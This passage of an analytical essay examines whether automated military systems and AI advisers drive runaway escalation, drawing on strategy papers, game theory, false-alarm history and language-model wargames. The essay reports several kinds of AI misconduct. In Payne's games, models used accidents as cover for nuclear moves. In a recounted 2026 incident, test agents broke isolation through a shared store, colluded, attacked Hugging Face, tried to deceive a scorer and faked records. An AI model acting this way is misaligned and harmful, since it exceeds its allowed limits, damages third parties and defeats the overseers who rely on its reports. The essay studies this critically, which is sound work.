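Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, bases his doubts on the economics of decision-making. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment about what matters, and an action. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, which makes good data and settled judgment more valuable. A weather program can give the chance of rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Companies can have both good data and settled judgment because their customers make similar choices millions of times under stable rules. Both are harder to get in war, because wars are rare, the enemy lies, and allies and ministers disagree about what they are fighting for.

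AI also works best on problems that change slowly, so if it did speed up war, it would undermine one of the conditions it needs. Lindsay jokes that war at machine speed will always be 10 years away. He expects armed forces to automate mostly work that is already routine, as in logistics, personnel and medicine, and to need more people to keep the machines useful.

His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles with an automated system. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the project, arguing that nobody could write reliable software for it without knowing the enemy's weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and the US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this. A missile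 battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas gave good reasons to distrust such software, but a government might field it anyway. Faulty software can start an exchange as easily as sound software. Lindsay himself writes that armed services and contractors have incentives to oversell AI. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) also points to rivalry between services, a "can-do" culture, and program managers who misrepresent their projects' prospects to win funding.

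A more serious objection is that runaway escalation doesn't require clever machines. The launch program over the strait counts drones and multiplies by 1.5, which takes little data and no judgment. Lindsay accepts that automation can succeed at narrow, well-defined tasks, and shooting down missiles at close range is one. His theory therefore suggests that people will keep running campaigns while machines take over engagements that last seconds, where an escalation loop would be fastest. His account of the technology is also dated, since today's models handle long chains of reasoning far better than those of 2023. His point about the uncertainty of war depends less on the state of AI.

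Lindsay does not expect automated forces to bring peace either. He thinks their opponents will avoid fighting them directly and instead prolong the war, spread it to other regions or attack civilians. This would slow escalation but not necessarily reduce its scale.

### What leaders want to control

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, carefully sets out the case that limits are unnecessary. He also sets out the opposite case, and thinks that each may hold at a different stage of the technology. His paper is part of a spring 2026 Texas National Security Review roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability, the condition in which rivals deter each other and neither has a reason to escalate to nuclear use. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, describe the contributors as "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium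 term, so the roundtable as a whole does not support the view that limits are unnecessary.

Horowitz points out that many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation, so they avoid limiting their own options. Officers want weapons that work, and the difficulty of fully testing AI has been a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. He also notes that nuclear war plans already account for a conventional war going badly, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

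However, a test is only as reliable as its assumptions about the opponent. Suppose A's engineers test their launch program, which has a gain of 1.5, against a simulated rival with a gain of 0.6. The product is 0.9, so every exchange dies away and the program passes. Against the real B, whose gain is also 1.5, the product is 2.25, so exchanges escalate, even if A's engineers did their jobs well and A's ministers wanted only to keep control.

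An institution can also amplify an error that one of its members then has to stop. Trinkunas and Lin retell a case from Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off the intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases in the region, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun. An officer realized the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. People did damp the response, as the optimists would expect, but only after the air force's own alarm system had escalated an intruder alert into a false warning of war.

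### Whether better warning would steady a crisis

Optimists also think AI could make leaders less hasty. Software that recognized a launch three minutes sooner would give a president nine minutes to decide instead of the six that Reagan complained of. Horowitz thinks such extra time could let leaders think more slowly and carefully, and make a hasty response to a false warning less likely. Trinkunas and Lin add that AI might help leaders distinguish real signals from noise in a crisis, and that surveillance from space gives them more time to understand events.

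They also suggest that new technology could protect a defender's missiles. An attacker who relies on AI to find mobile launchers has to worry that the defender has fooled its sensors or corrupted its training data, which makes a first strike less attractive. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the hope for better warning, because if sensors are easy to fool, launchers are safer but warnings are less reliable. To get both benefits, a country would have to deceive its enemy's sensors while protecting its own.

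Pessimists doubt that anyone can arrange this. According to *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, another contributor, warns that the risk of manipulated data grows as surveillance networks rely more on AI. Engineers also have almost no real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so they must use simulated ones. The president might not get the extra three minutes, and a rival could eliminate them with faster or stealthier missiles. A government that trusted its software might also cut the staff who check it.

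Horowitz expects users of a new military technology to trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. An AI warning system might therefore mislead overconfident generals for some years, and sceptical ones might later ignore its correct report that an alarm is false. On this account, most of the benefit comes in the last stage, and a crisis could easily happen before then.

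The war in Ukraine gives some support to the view that limits are unnecessary. Both sides have used drones, cyberattacks and precise long-range missiles, and Russia has used hypersonic ones. Trinkunas and Lin observe that none of this has so far led to nuclear escalation, though they say it is too early to draw firm lessons. The war shows that governments can fight with new weapons without resorting to nuclear ones, but it does not test what happens when two automated systems respond to each other without waiting for a government to decide.

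### The competition for speed as a game

Those who expect limits to fail argue that good intentions are not enough when a rival may be faster. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can decide and act before an opponent can respond. Horowitz describes how this pressure could reach nuclear forces. A government that fears losing a conventional war before it has time to think may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance to fire.

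Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines how faster, more autonomous weapons might affect deterrence. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites it among works that expect a self-fulfilling spiral, in which each side automates because it believes that moving first will give it an advantage.

Game theory shows why such a spiral can be hard to avoid. Suppose A and B each choose every year whether to require an officer's approval for launches (restrained) or let the software launch by itself (fast). The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

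| | B is restrained | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is restrained** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer 3 each to 1 each, but A gains a point by going fast whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is restrained and 1 instead of 0 if B is fast. B is in the same position. If they choose only once, both go fast and get 1 each.

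Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each side starts out restrained and threatens to go fast permanently if it catches the other cheating. Suppose also that each year counts for 80 per cent as much as the year before, because governments care less about the distant future and the rivalry may end. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 and so on, or 15 in total. If A cheats and B finds out after a year, A gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, which is worth only 8 after the same discounting, so A does better by staying restrained.

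Hidden cheating changes the result. If B takes four years to find out, cheating is worth 13.9 to A, still less than 15. If B takes five years, it is worth 15.1, and A should cheat. In general, restraint survives with these payoffs if

wⁿ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

where w is the weight of each year relative to the one before and n is the number of years before discovery. A patient government with a weight of 0.9 would stay restrained even if discovery took ten years. One that expected war soon, and had a weight of 0.5, would cheat unless discovery took only a year.

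A could plausibly hide the removal of the approval step for a long time, because a software update could remove it without moving any drone, radar or officer. Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. B might notice that A's launches had become faster, but A could program a delay for peacetime and remove it in a crisis.

Restraint can fail even when cheating is discovered quickly, if a first move could be decisive. The threat of later punishment is a weak deterrent when the victim may be unable to carry it out. Suppose that cheating also gives A a chance of winning the rivalry outright in the first year, and that victory is worth 40. If A fails to win, B finds out and A gets 8, as before. A then does better by cheating if its chance of winning is above about 22 per cent.

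Restraint can also collapse if both sides know the year in which it will end. Neither has a reason to keep it in that final year, so neither can offer it as a reward for restraint the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Mistakes can also end restraint. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly accuses the other of cheating, and the threatened response is to abandon restraint for good, it will last ten years on average. Regular meetings to review suspicious events, like those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, would help it last longer.

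The optimists' best reply is that the table assumes, without proving it, that the faster side gains. Lindsay doubts that automated forces will win quick political victories. If he is right, and going fast against a restrained rival is worth 2 instead of 4, then restraint is the best response to restraint, and A should choose it as long as it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The two sides would no longer need to threaten each other, though they would still need trust. However, governments act on the advantage they expect, and the optimism that Lin describes could lead them to keep expecting a payoff of 4 long after the real one had fallen.

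Horowitz thinks the temptation to automate depends above all on how confident a country is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure its forces would survive has less to fear from a faster rival. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber, while Russian sources have speculated about building uncrewed nuclear bombers. North Korea and Pakistan, whose forces are more vulnerable, might be more tempted to automate. Horowitz adds that dictators may value machines because soldiers can disobey. If only one side adopts a cap, it may fall behind, as the capped arms race showed, but that is less dangerous for a country with a secure second strike.

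### Whether a limit on tactical AI would contain it

Many armed forces favour a compromise in which machines handle tactical tasks and people make strategic decisions. Johnson argues that this would do little to contain the strategic effects, because tactical decisions have strategic consequences. Even if A's software classifies 54 launches as tactical, ministers in both A and B still have to deal with 54 drones over the strait.

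The compromise also relies on a boundary between the machine's predictions and the person's judgment. Johnson expects several pressures to blur it. Tired officers hand over more of their thinking to the machine. Bureaucracies resist change and bend intelligence to suit policy. Governments fear that a rival will move first, and allies and adversaries differ over how much risk to accept. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that a machine has power over people if it selects the information they see. Suppose A's sensors are tracking 40 aircraft and the officer's screen shows only the five with the highest threat scores. The officer still makes the decision, but without seeing the 35 aircraft that the software left out.

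Speed makes such errors harder to correct. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part quickly affects the others. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled systems need central control, so an organization struggles to provide both. Johnson finds that American plans for joint command and articles in China's main military newspaper both favour faster decision cycles without addressing the strategic consequences. If those texts reflect policy, both countries are leaning toward the bottom right corner of the table.

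Johnson's argument is conceptual and does not rest on observed cases of escalation. He still calls for robust boundaries, along with more human involvement at every level. The engineers' best reply is that a limit need not depend on the boundary between prediction and judgment. A lock that stops A's program at 40 drones works whatever the officer sees or believes. Johnson's objection is therefore stronger against rules about who decides than against limits on what a machine can do. It still applies in part to the lock, because a minister looking at a screen full of threats may order someone to raise the limit.

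### The argument for guaranteed retaliation

A few strategists would automate nuclear retaliation, a decision that most governments say they will keep for people. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019) that faster and stealthier weapons might leave an American president too little time to order retaliation. They suggested an automated system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. An enemy could then not prevent retaliation by killing the president before the order went out.

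How much a guaranteed response adds to deterrence depends on the attacker's alternatives. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a first strike that went unanswered and lose 1,000 if retaliation came. Striking is better than not striking only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent, so making retaliation certain adds very little. Now suppose the attacker thinks that war is coming anyway and that it will lose 500 by waiting. Striking is then better than waiting if the chance of retaliation is below about 50 per cent. A guaranteed response would add much more to deterrence in this kind of crisis, which is the kind that worries its advocates.

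Guaranteed retaliation might also calm the country that has it, because leaders who know it will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Nicholas Thompson reported this defence of Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system, in Wired in 2009. By most accounts, which Horowitz summarizes, Perimeter would check for a response from the General Staff after it detected a nuclear attack. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Because Moscow kept it secret, Perimeter could hardly deter American leaders, though it could still reassure Soviet ones.

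The main objection is that a system that responds automatically to an attack would also respond automatically to a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. With a fully automatic trigger, no one would have been there to make that judgment. If such a trigger had a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 5 per cent. If both sides had one, the chance would be nearly 10 per cent.

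Trinkunas and Lin describe a less dangerous way for the United States to gain the same assurance. It could give up its land-based missiles and rely on submarines and bombers. Schelling's argument implies that the president could then wait for proof of an attack. Not every country can afford enough submarines, and Horowitz expects countries that fear losing their leaders and weapons in a first strike to be the least willing to sign a ban on automatic triggers. Their rivals could reduce the temptation to use such triggers by leaving some of those weapons safe from attack, but few military planners would recommend this.

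## Whether automated responses do run away

Nobody has yet seen two automated armies fight each other, so the evidence on runaway escalation comes from games, false alarms and accidents with civilian software. Each shows only part of how two automated systems might escalate by reacting to each other. In a game, the two sides respond to each other's moves, but not at the speed of a real conflict. In a false alarm, a real military reacts to a mistaken signal, but its rival rarely notices in time to respond. In the largest civilian accident, in July 2026, an attack spread quickly among copies of one AI model, but no rival system fought back.

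### A wargame with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia, in which human players could set their forces to different levels of autonomy. The paper reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also gave their machines more autonomy. Over the strait, A's minister could do the same by withdrawing the officer's power of approval, so that B takes A's threats seriously. A's gain would stay at 1.5, but its lag would fall from five minutes to six seconds.

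A single wargame can show one way that rivals could end up at war, but not how often it would happen. The result is also partly circular, because the players and referees decide what the imaginary machines do. If they expect machines to escalate quickly, the machines in the game will do so.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can also have language models play the game instead of people. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues did this with eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model in any one game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: most models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

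In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games totalling 329 turns, with one model leading each of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score of up to 1,000 and hid the scores from the models.

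At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne also counted how opponents responded to threats and strikes. Of 268 nuclear-level moves with an observable reply, only 25 per cent led the opponent to de-escalate. For actual strikes, the figure was 18 per cent.

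The game included accidents like the faulty shift change over the strait. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. In passages that Payne quotes, models treated their own accidents as opportunities. Claude's reasoning described one as cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and GPT-5.2's described another as a chance to seem reckless. A hotline between such systems would be less useful than it looks, because the side that made the mistake might prefer to exploit it.

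According to Payne's main text, accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option and the accident rule raised it to the maximum, although some of his footnotes record the maximum as the model's own choice. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

### How much the rules of the game explain

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, so the absence of concessions reflects the rules as much as the models. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. A side could also win with a nuclear strike, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out war in the same turn.

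The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they told each leader that the opponent was about to strike, that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini followed these instructions and, by the fourth turn, had launched its only deliberate all-out war.

But the rules can't explain everything, because different pairs of models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against whole cities and ended after 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland base in 19 turns. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence because each pair played only one game, but it fits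 the point about the strait that the outcome depends on the two gains together.

Time limits seem to have changed GPT-5.2 most. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest scores was 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Payne concedes that he cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, since the games with deadlines also had higher stakes. Even so, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged the model to be restrained.

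### Changing the question

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI varied the wording that Payne held fixed. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, each ending in a multiple-choice question. The team changed which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was an option. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

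In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the model most likely to choose no escalation. The added sentences raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

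The 1.9 per cent rate is far below Payne's 95 per cent partly because the first counts single answers and the second counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 per cent of games that long would contain one. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the briefings, the different models or the presence of an opponent. Jensen and colleagues posed single questions with no opponent to react, so their results show how a model tends to answer but not how an exchange develops.

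They also found that the models were inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Such a system does not have a single gain. Suppose that the gain over the strait is either 1.5 or 0.5 for each wave, at random and with equal probability. The average gain is 1, so the average wave stays at 16 drones. But a typical exchange, with five waves at each gain, shrinks to about four drones after ten waves. About one exchange in 1,000 has the higher gain all ten times and reaches more than 900 drones. An engineer who ran the pair 20 times would have about a one in three chance of seeing no exchange end with a wave of more than 100 drones, and might conclude that the software was safe.

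Shrivastava and colleagues also changed models' decisions in a simulated military crisis by rewording the prompt or running the same prompt again, and Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A model's measured escalation rate therefore depends partly on how it is tested. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the models a launch budget, an automatic pause or any other built-in limit, so their work cannot show whether such controls would help.

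### Why a model in a role says little about a weapon

A model playing a leader is continuing a story about one, and it draws on the character it has been given and on its training text, which includes decades of Cold War strategy. Payne's briefing described one country's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly paraphrasing the briefing. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is a fair defence of his comparison between models, but it doesn't show that either role resembles a real job for military software.

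The launch program over the strait turns radar tracks into launches by a rule its engineers chose. A language model in a real headquarters would more likely summarize reports or draft options for a commander, with other software and staff checking some of its work. Its answers would depend on that setting, as the models' answers did in Payne's game. To learn how a fielded system behaves, a military would have to test that system, with its actual inputs, delays and limits, against something that behaves like the rival's system.

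Payne's turns have no fixed length either. An exchange that reached nuclear use on the fourth turn might represent four minutes or four weeks, so we can't tell from the games whether people would have had time to intervene. The games are better evidence of what a model might recommend to someone who asks it for advice. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. A commander who relied on such advice might become more aggressive too.

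### A simulated arms race

The slower loop, in which countries build up weapons over years, is easier to simulate because the modeller doesn't need to reproduce anyone's reasoning. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024), working at the Dutch research organization TNO, simulated it by adding budgets, technology and production delays to a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations. They drew on published research and interviews with Dutch defence specialists. In the model, one country starts out stronger, but the other's economy grows faster. Each builds autonomous systems according to how strong it thinks the other is and how large a lead it wants. Wilmes and van Waas ran the model many times, varying the quantities they were unsure of.

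Most runs ended in an arms race. The exceptions were runs in which the leading country kept a strong economy and its rival could not develop advanced systems. When a race occurred, the leading country usually lost its advantage.

An arms race in most runs of a model does not mean that one is likely, because the share of such runs depends on the range of values the modellers try. In Richardson's symmetrical race with restraint at 0.5, arms grow without limit whenever the reaction coefficient is above 0.5. If a modeller draws that coefficient evenly from between 0 and 1, arms grow without limit in half the runs. If the range is 0.4 to 1, they do so in five out of six. An arms race is also to some extent built into the model, because each country wants a lead over the other.

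Wilmes and van Waas also warn that the leading country risks losing if its ethical standards require more human control. Their model represents human control as a need for more operators with longer training. Because the model leaves out fighting, it includes the burden of these operators but not the benefit of their stopping a mistaken attack. In the model, hindering the rival's technology usually preserved the leader's advantage. This might work less well in practice, because the model also leaves out diplomacy and trade, and an embargo on computer chips could increase the grievances that drive a race.

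### Three false alarms

The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 involved real weapons and delays. A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) covers the first two, as does a study by the General Accounting Office (1981), the American government's auditor. The 1983 alarm happened in the Soviet Union and became widely known only in the 1990s.

| Date | What the machine reported | How long people had | What stopped the process |
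|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | About six minutes passed before officers ruled it out | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then many more | Under 15 minutes if the missiles had been fired close to the coast | The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers on different screens disagreed |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more | A few minutes, out of a flight time of about 30 | The officer on watch doubted the report, and ground radars did not confirm it |

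In 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at the American warning centre in Colorado, and the screens showed a simulated attack designed to look real. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. In 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar caused a false alarm. The warning centre constantly sent test messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers called off the alert. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

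In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls this the most prominent public case of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war, and notes that it did not involve machine learning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later explained that he doubted the warning because a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles. How close the world came to war is less certain than popular accounts suggest. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch, and they might have waited for radar confirmation.

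None of these alarms led to an escalation loop. The Americans took the first step in 1979 and 1980 by raising their readiness, but Soviet forces did not respond in kind before the Americans stood down. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev objected to the 1979 alarm in a message to President Jimmy Carter several days later. If Soviet software had watched for aircraft taking off and raised its own side's alert automatically, it could have reacted within the first six minutes. The Americans would then have faced a real Soviet alert as well as a false warning of an attack.

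In all three cases, people had a second source of information that did not share the fault. The exercise data in 1979 affected the computers but not the satellites and radars that supplied their data. But checking a second source takes time. Soviet ground radars could detect a missile only after it had risen above their horizon, many minutes after launch. Requiring radar confirmation would have filtered out the 1983 alarm, but in a real attack it would have used up much of the time left to respond.

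### What the caught alarms leave out

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly two a week, when staff had to evaluate whether a warning meant a possible attack. Four other warnings went further, to a conference that assessed a threat to North America. Alarming reports from machines were therefore routine, and people nearly always dealt with them early.

The serious cases are too few to show how reliable those people were. Suppose there were five serious false alarms, the four that Hart and Goldwater counted and Petrov's, and that people caught all five. If the chance of catching each one had been only 55 per cent, they would still have caught all five about one time in 20. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with any failure rate from close to zero up to 45 per cent.

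The record also has a selection problem, because historians can study only the alarms that didn't end in nuclear war. If one had, there might be nobody left to record it, or survivors might have recorded it as a deliberate attack. Payne similarly notes that the long absence of nuclear use may reflect a strong norm, or only the fact that anyone able to observe it must have survived. Secrecy hides other cases, since governments have little reason to publish their failures. The Soviet failure became known only after the Soviet Union, which had concealed it, collapsed.

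Less serious errors leave a record even when nobody catches them. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their crews failed to catch false alarms. These cases suggest that no false nuclear alarm has led to a launch partly because of the number of people and sensors between a warning and a launch, and perhaps partly because of luck.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The fastest recorded spread of unauthorized action among AI systems occurred in July 2026, when software agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from the safety organization Redwood Research wrote it. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about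 1,300 transcripts.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a target program through a specified flaw, and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents could download software from the same internal store. One found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help, and agents began exchanging messages through the store.

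| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
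| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

The number of agents posting on the board doubled about every half hour for the first three hours, then rose by less than half over the next three. More agents joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and about 1,200 took part in total.

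The attack itself spread faster among agents that were already in contact. An agent posted its method for reading Hugging Face's files, a second repeated it and posted the steps, and a third set up a place on the board to organize the work. Each contribution made joining easier for the next agent. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours, and about 700 joined in all. Many recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because it might help the others.

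About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model. METR suggests this may explain how they understood each other's very short messages. It may also help explain why so few held back, since copies of a model often respond to the same invitation in the same way. A military that relied on many copies of one model would face the same risk.

### How long it took to notice

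Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after they first read its files. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and 12 days after the first message on the board, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. For a process that doubles every half hour, a proportional correction needs reports less than about 45 minutes old.

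OpenAI had also intervened once already. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused the software store to fail. The company opened an investigation, paused some tests and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. It allowed tests to resume on 7 July. Within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents were leaving each other messages again, because the intervention had removed the messages but not the impossible tasks or the shared store. The launch programs over the strait would likewise start escalating again if both governments grounded their drones for an afternoon and then restarted them with the three-for-two rule unchanged.

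The investigators could not establish why the main wave of the attack ended. The agents stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, and an outside process probably shut them down, since they had not been discussing an approaching end to their runs. If so, the attack was a runaway, because both this shutdown and Hugging Face's lockout came from outside the loop.

The agents may have escalated in response to a check that was never active. They had worked out within four hours how to produce the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did not rely on this method because they had read that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never switched on such a check. The agents spent the next few days trying to deceive the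 supposed scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Rival states can escalate in a similar way, in response to a capability that the other side doesn't have.

The account has weaknesses. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and found these agents unreliable, and they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its main conclusions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent had faked part of its own record. A military inquiry into an automated exchange could face the same problem of faked records, because its evidence would come from the logs of the machines involved.

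### Why this is only partial evidence

The loop at Hugging Face ran between cooperating agents, but a flash war requires one between opponents. No automated defence struck back at OpenAI, so the agents never had to respond to a counterattack. Hugging Face could end its part of the incident by revoking passwords. If one of two hostile militaries did the same, it might look like preparation for an attack, and the other side's software might respond.

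The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, given many of them impossible tasks and deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. A weapon would have a narrower task and, ideally, tighter limits. But these agents had limits too. They were supposed to be isolated, and they got around that through a software store that nobody had thought of as a communication channel.

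The incident provides rare evidence on speed. Bradford Tousley, the former DARPA official, expected things to go wrong in milliseconds in cyberspace. Here, more than two days passed between the first message and the first break-in, because the agents had to search, experiment and share results. Once they had a working method, hundreds joined within hours. AI agents may therefore prepare for a long time, during which an attentive supervisor could intervene, and then escalate suddenly, leaving much less time. Defences that counterattack by a fixed rule would not need this preparation.

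### Frequency, speed and cause

There is no known public record of two automated military systems escalating against each other, and Scharre knew of no public example in cyberspace. This offers limited reassurance, because most automated weapons in service, such as ships' close-in guns, do not react to each other in a loop, and armed forces would probably classify any incident between systems that did.

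Nobody can yet estimate how often encounters between opposing automated systems run away. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 do, a researcher would need to observe about 3,000 encounters between live systems with no runaway escalation. No government publishes a count of such encounters. Horowitz similarly says that there is not enough evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability. The high escalation rates in simulations cannot be used as an estimate, because changing the rules or the wording can change the rate.

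The evidence on cause is better. Exercise data triggered one of the two American false alarms, and a cheap chip triggered the other. Both triggers were trivial, and what happened next depended on how people and machines were connected. Similarly, at Hugging Face, one request for help became an attack because hundreds of similar agents could read it. A military probably cannot prevent every trigger, because it cannot foresee them all. It has more control over which systems can trigger each other, how strongly they respond, and whether a second source can be used to check the first.

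No one has measured how fast an escalation loop between armed opponents runs. The closest substitute is data from financial markets, where exchanges record every order and rival trading programs react to each other within seconds, as they did in the crash of May 2010.

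## What automatic trading halts show

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Part of that fall was sudden, and prices recovered most of that part within half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their report is the main source for the claim, popular with advocates of military circuit breakers, that a short automatic pause can end a runaway interaction between machines.

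### Thirteen minutes in May

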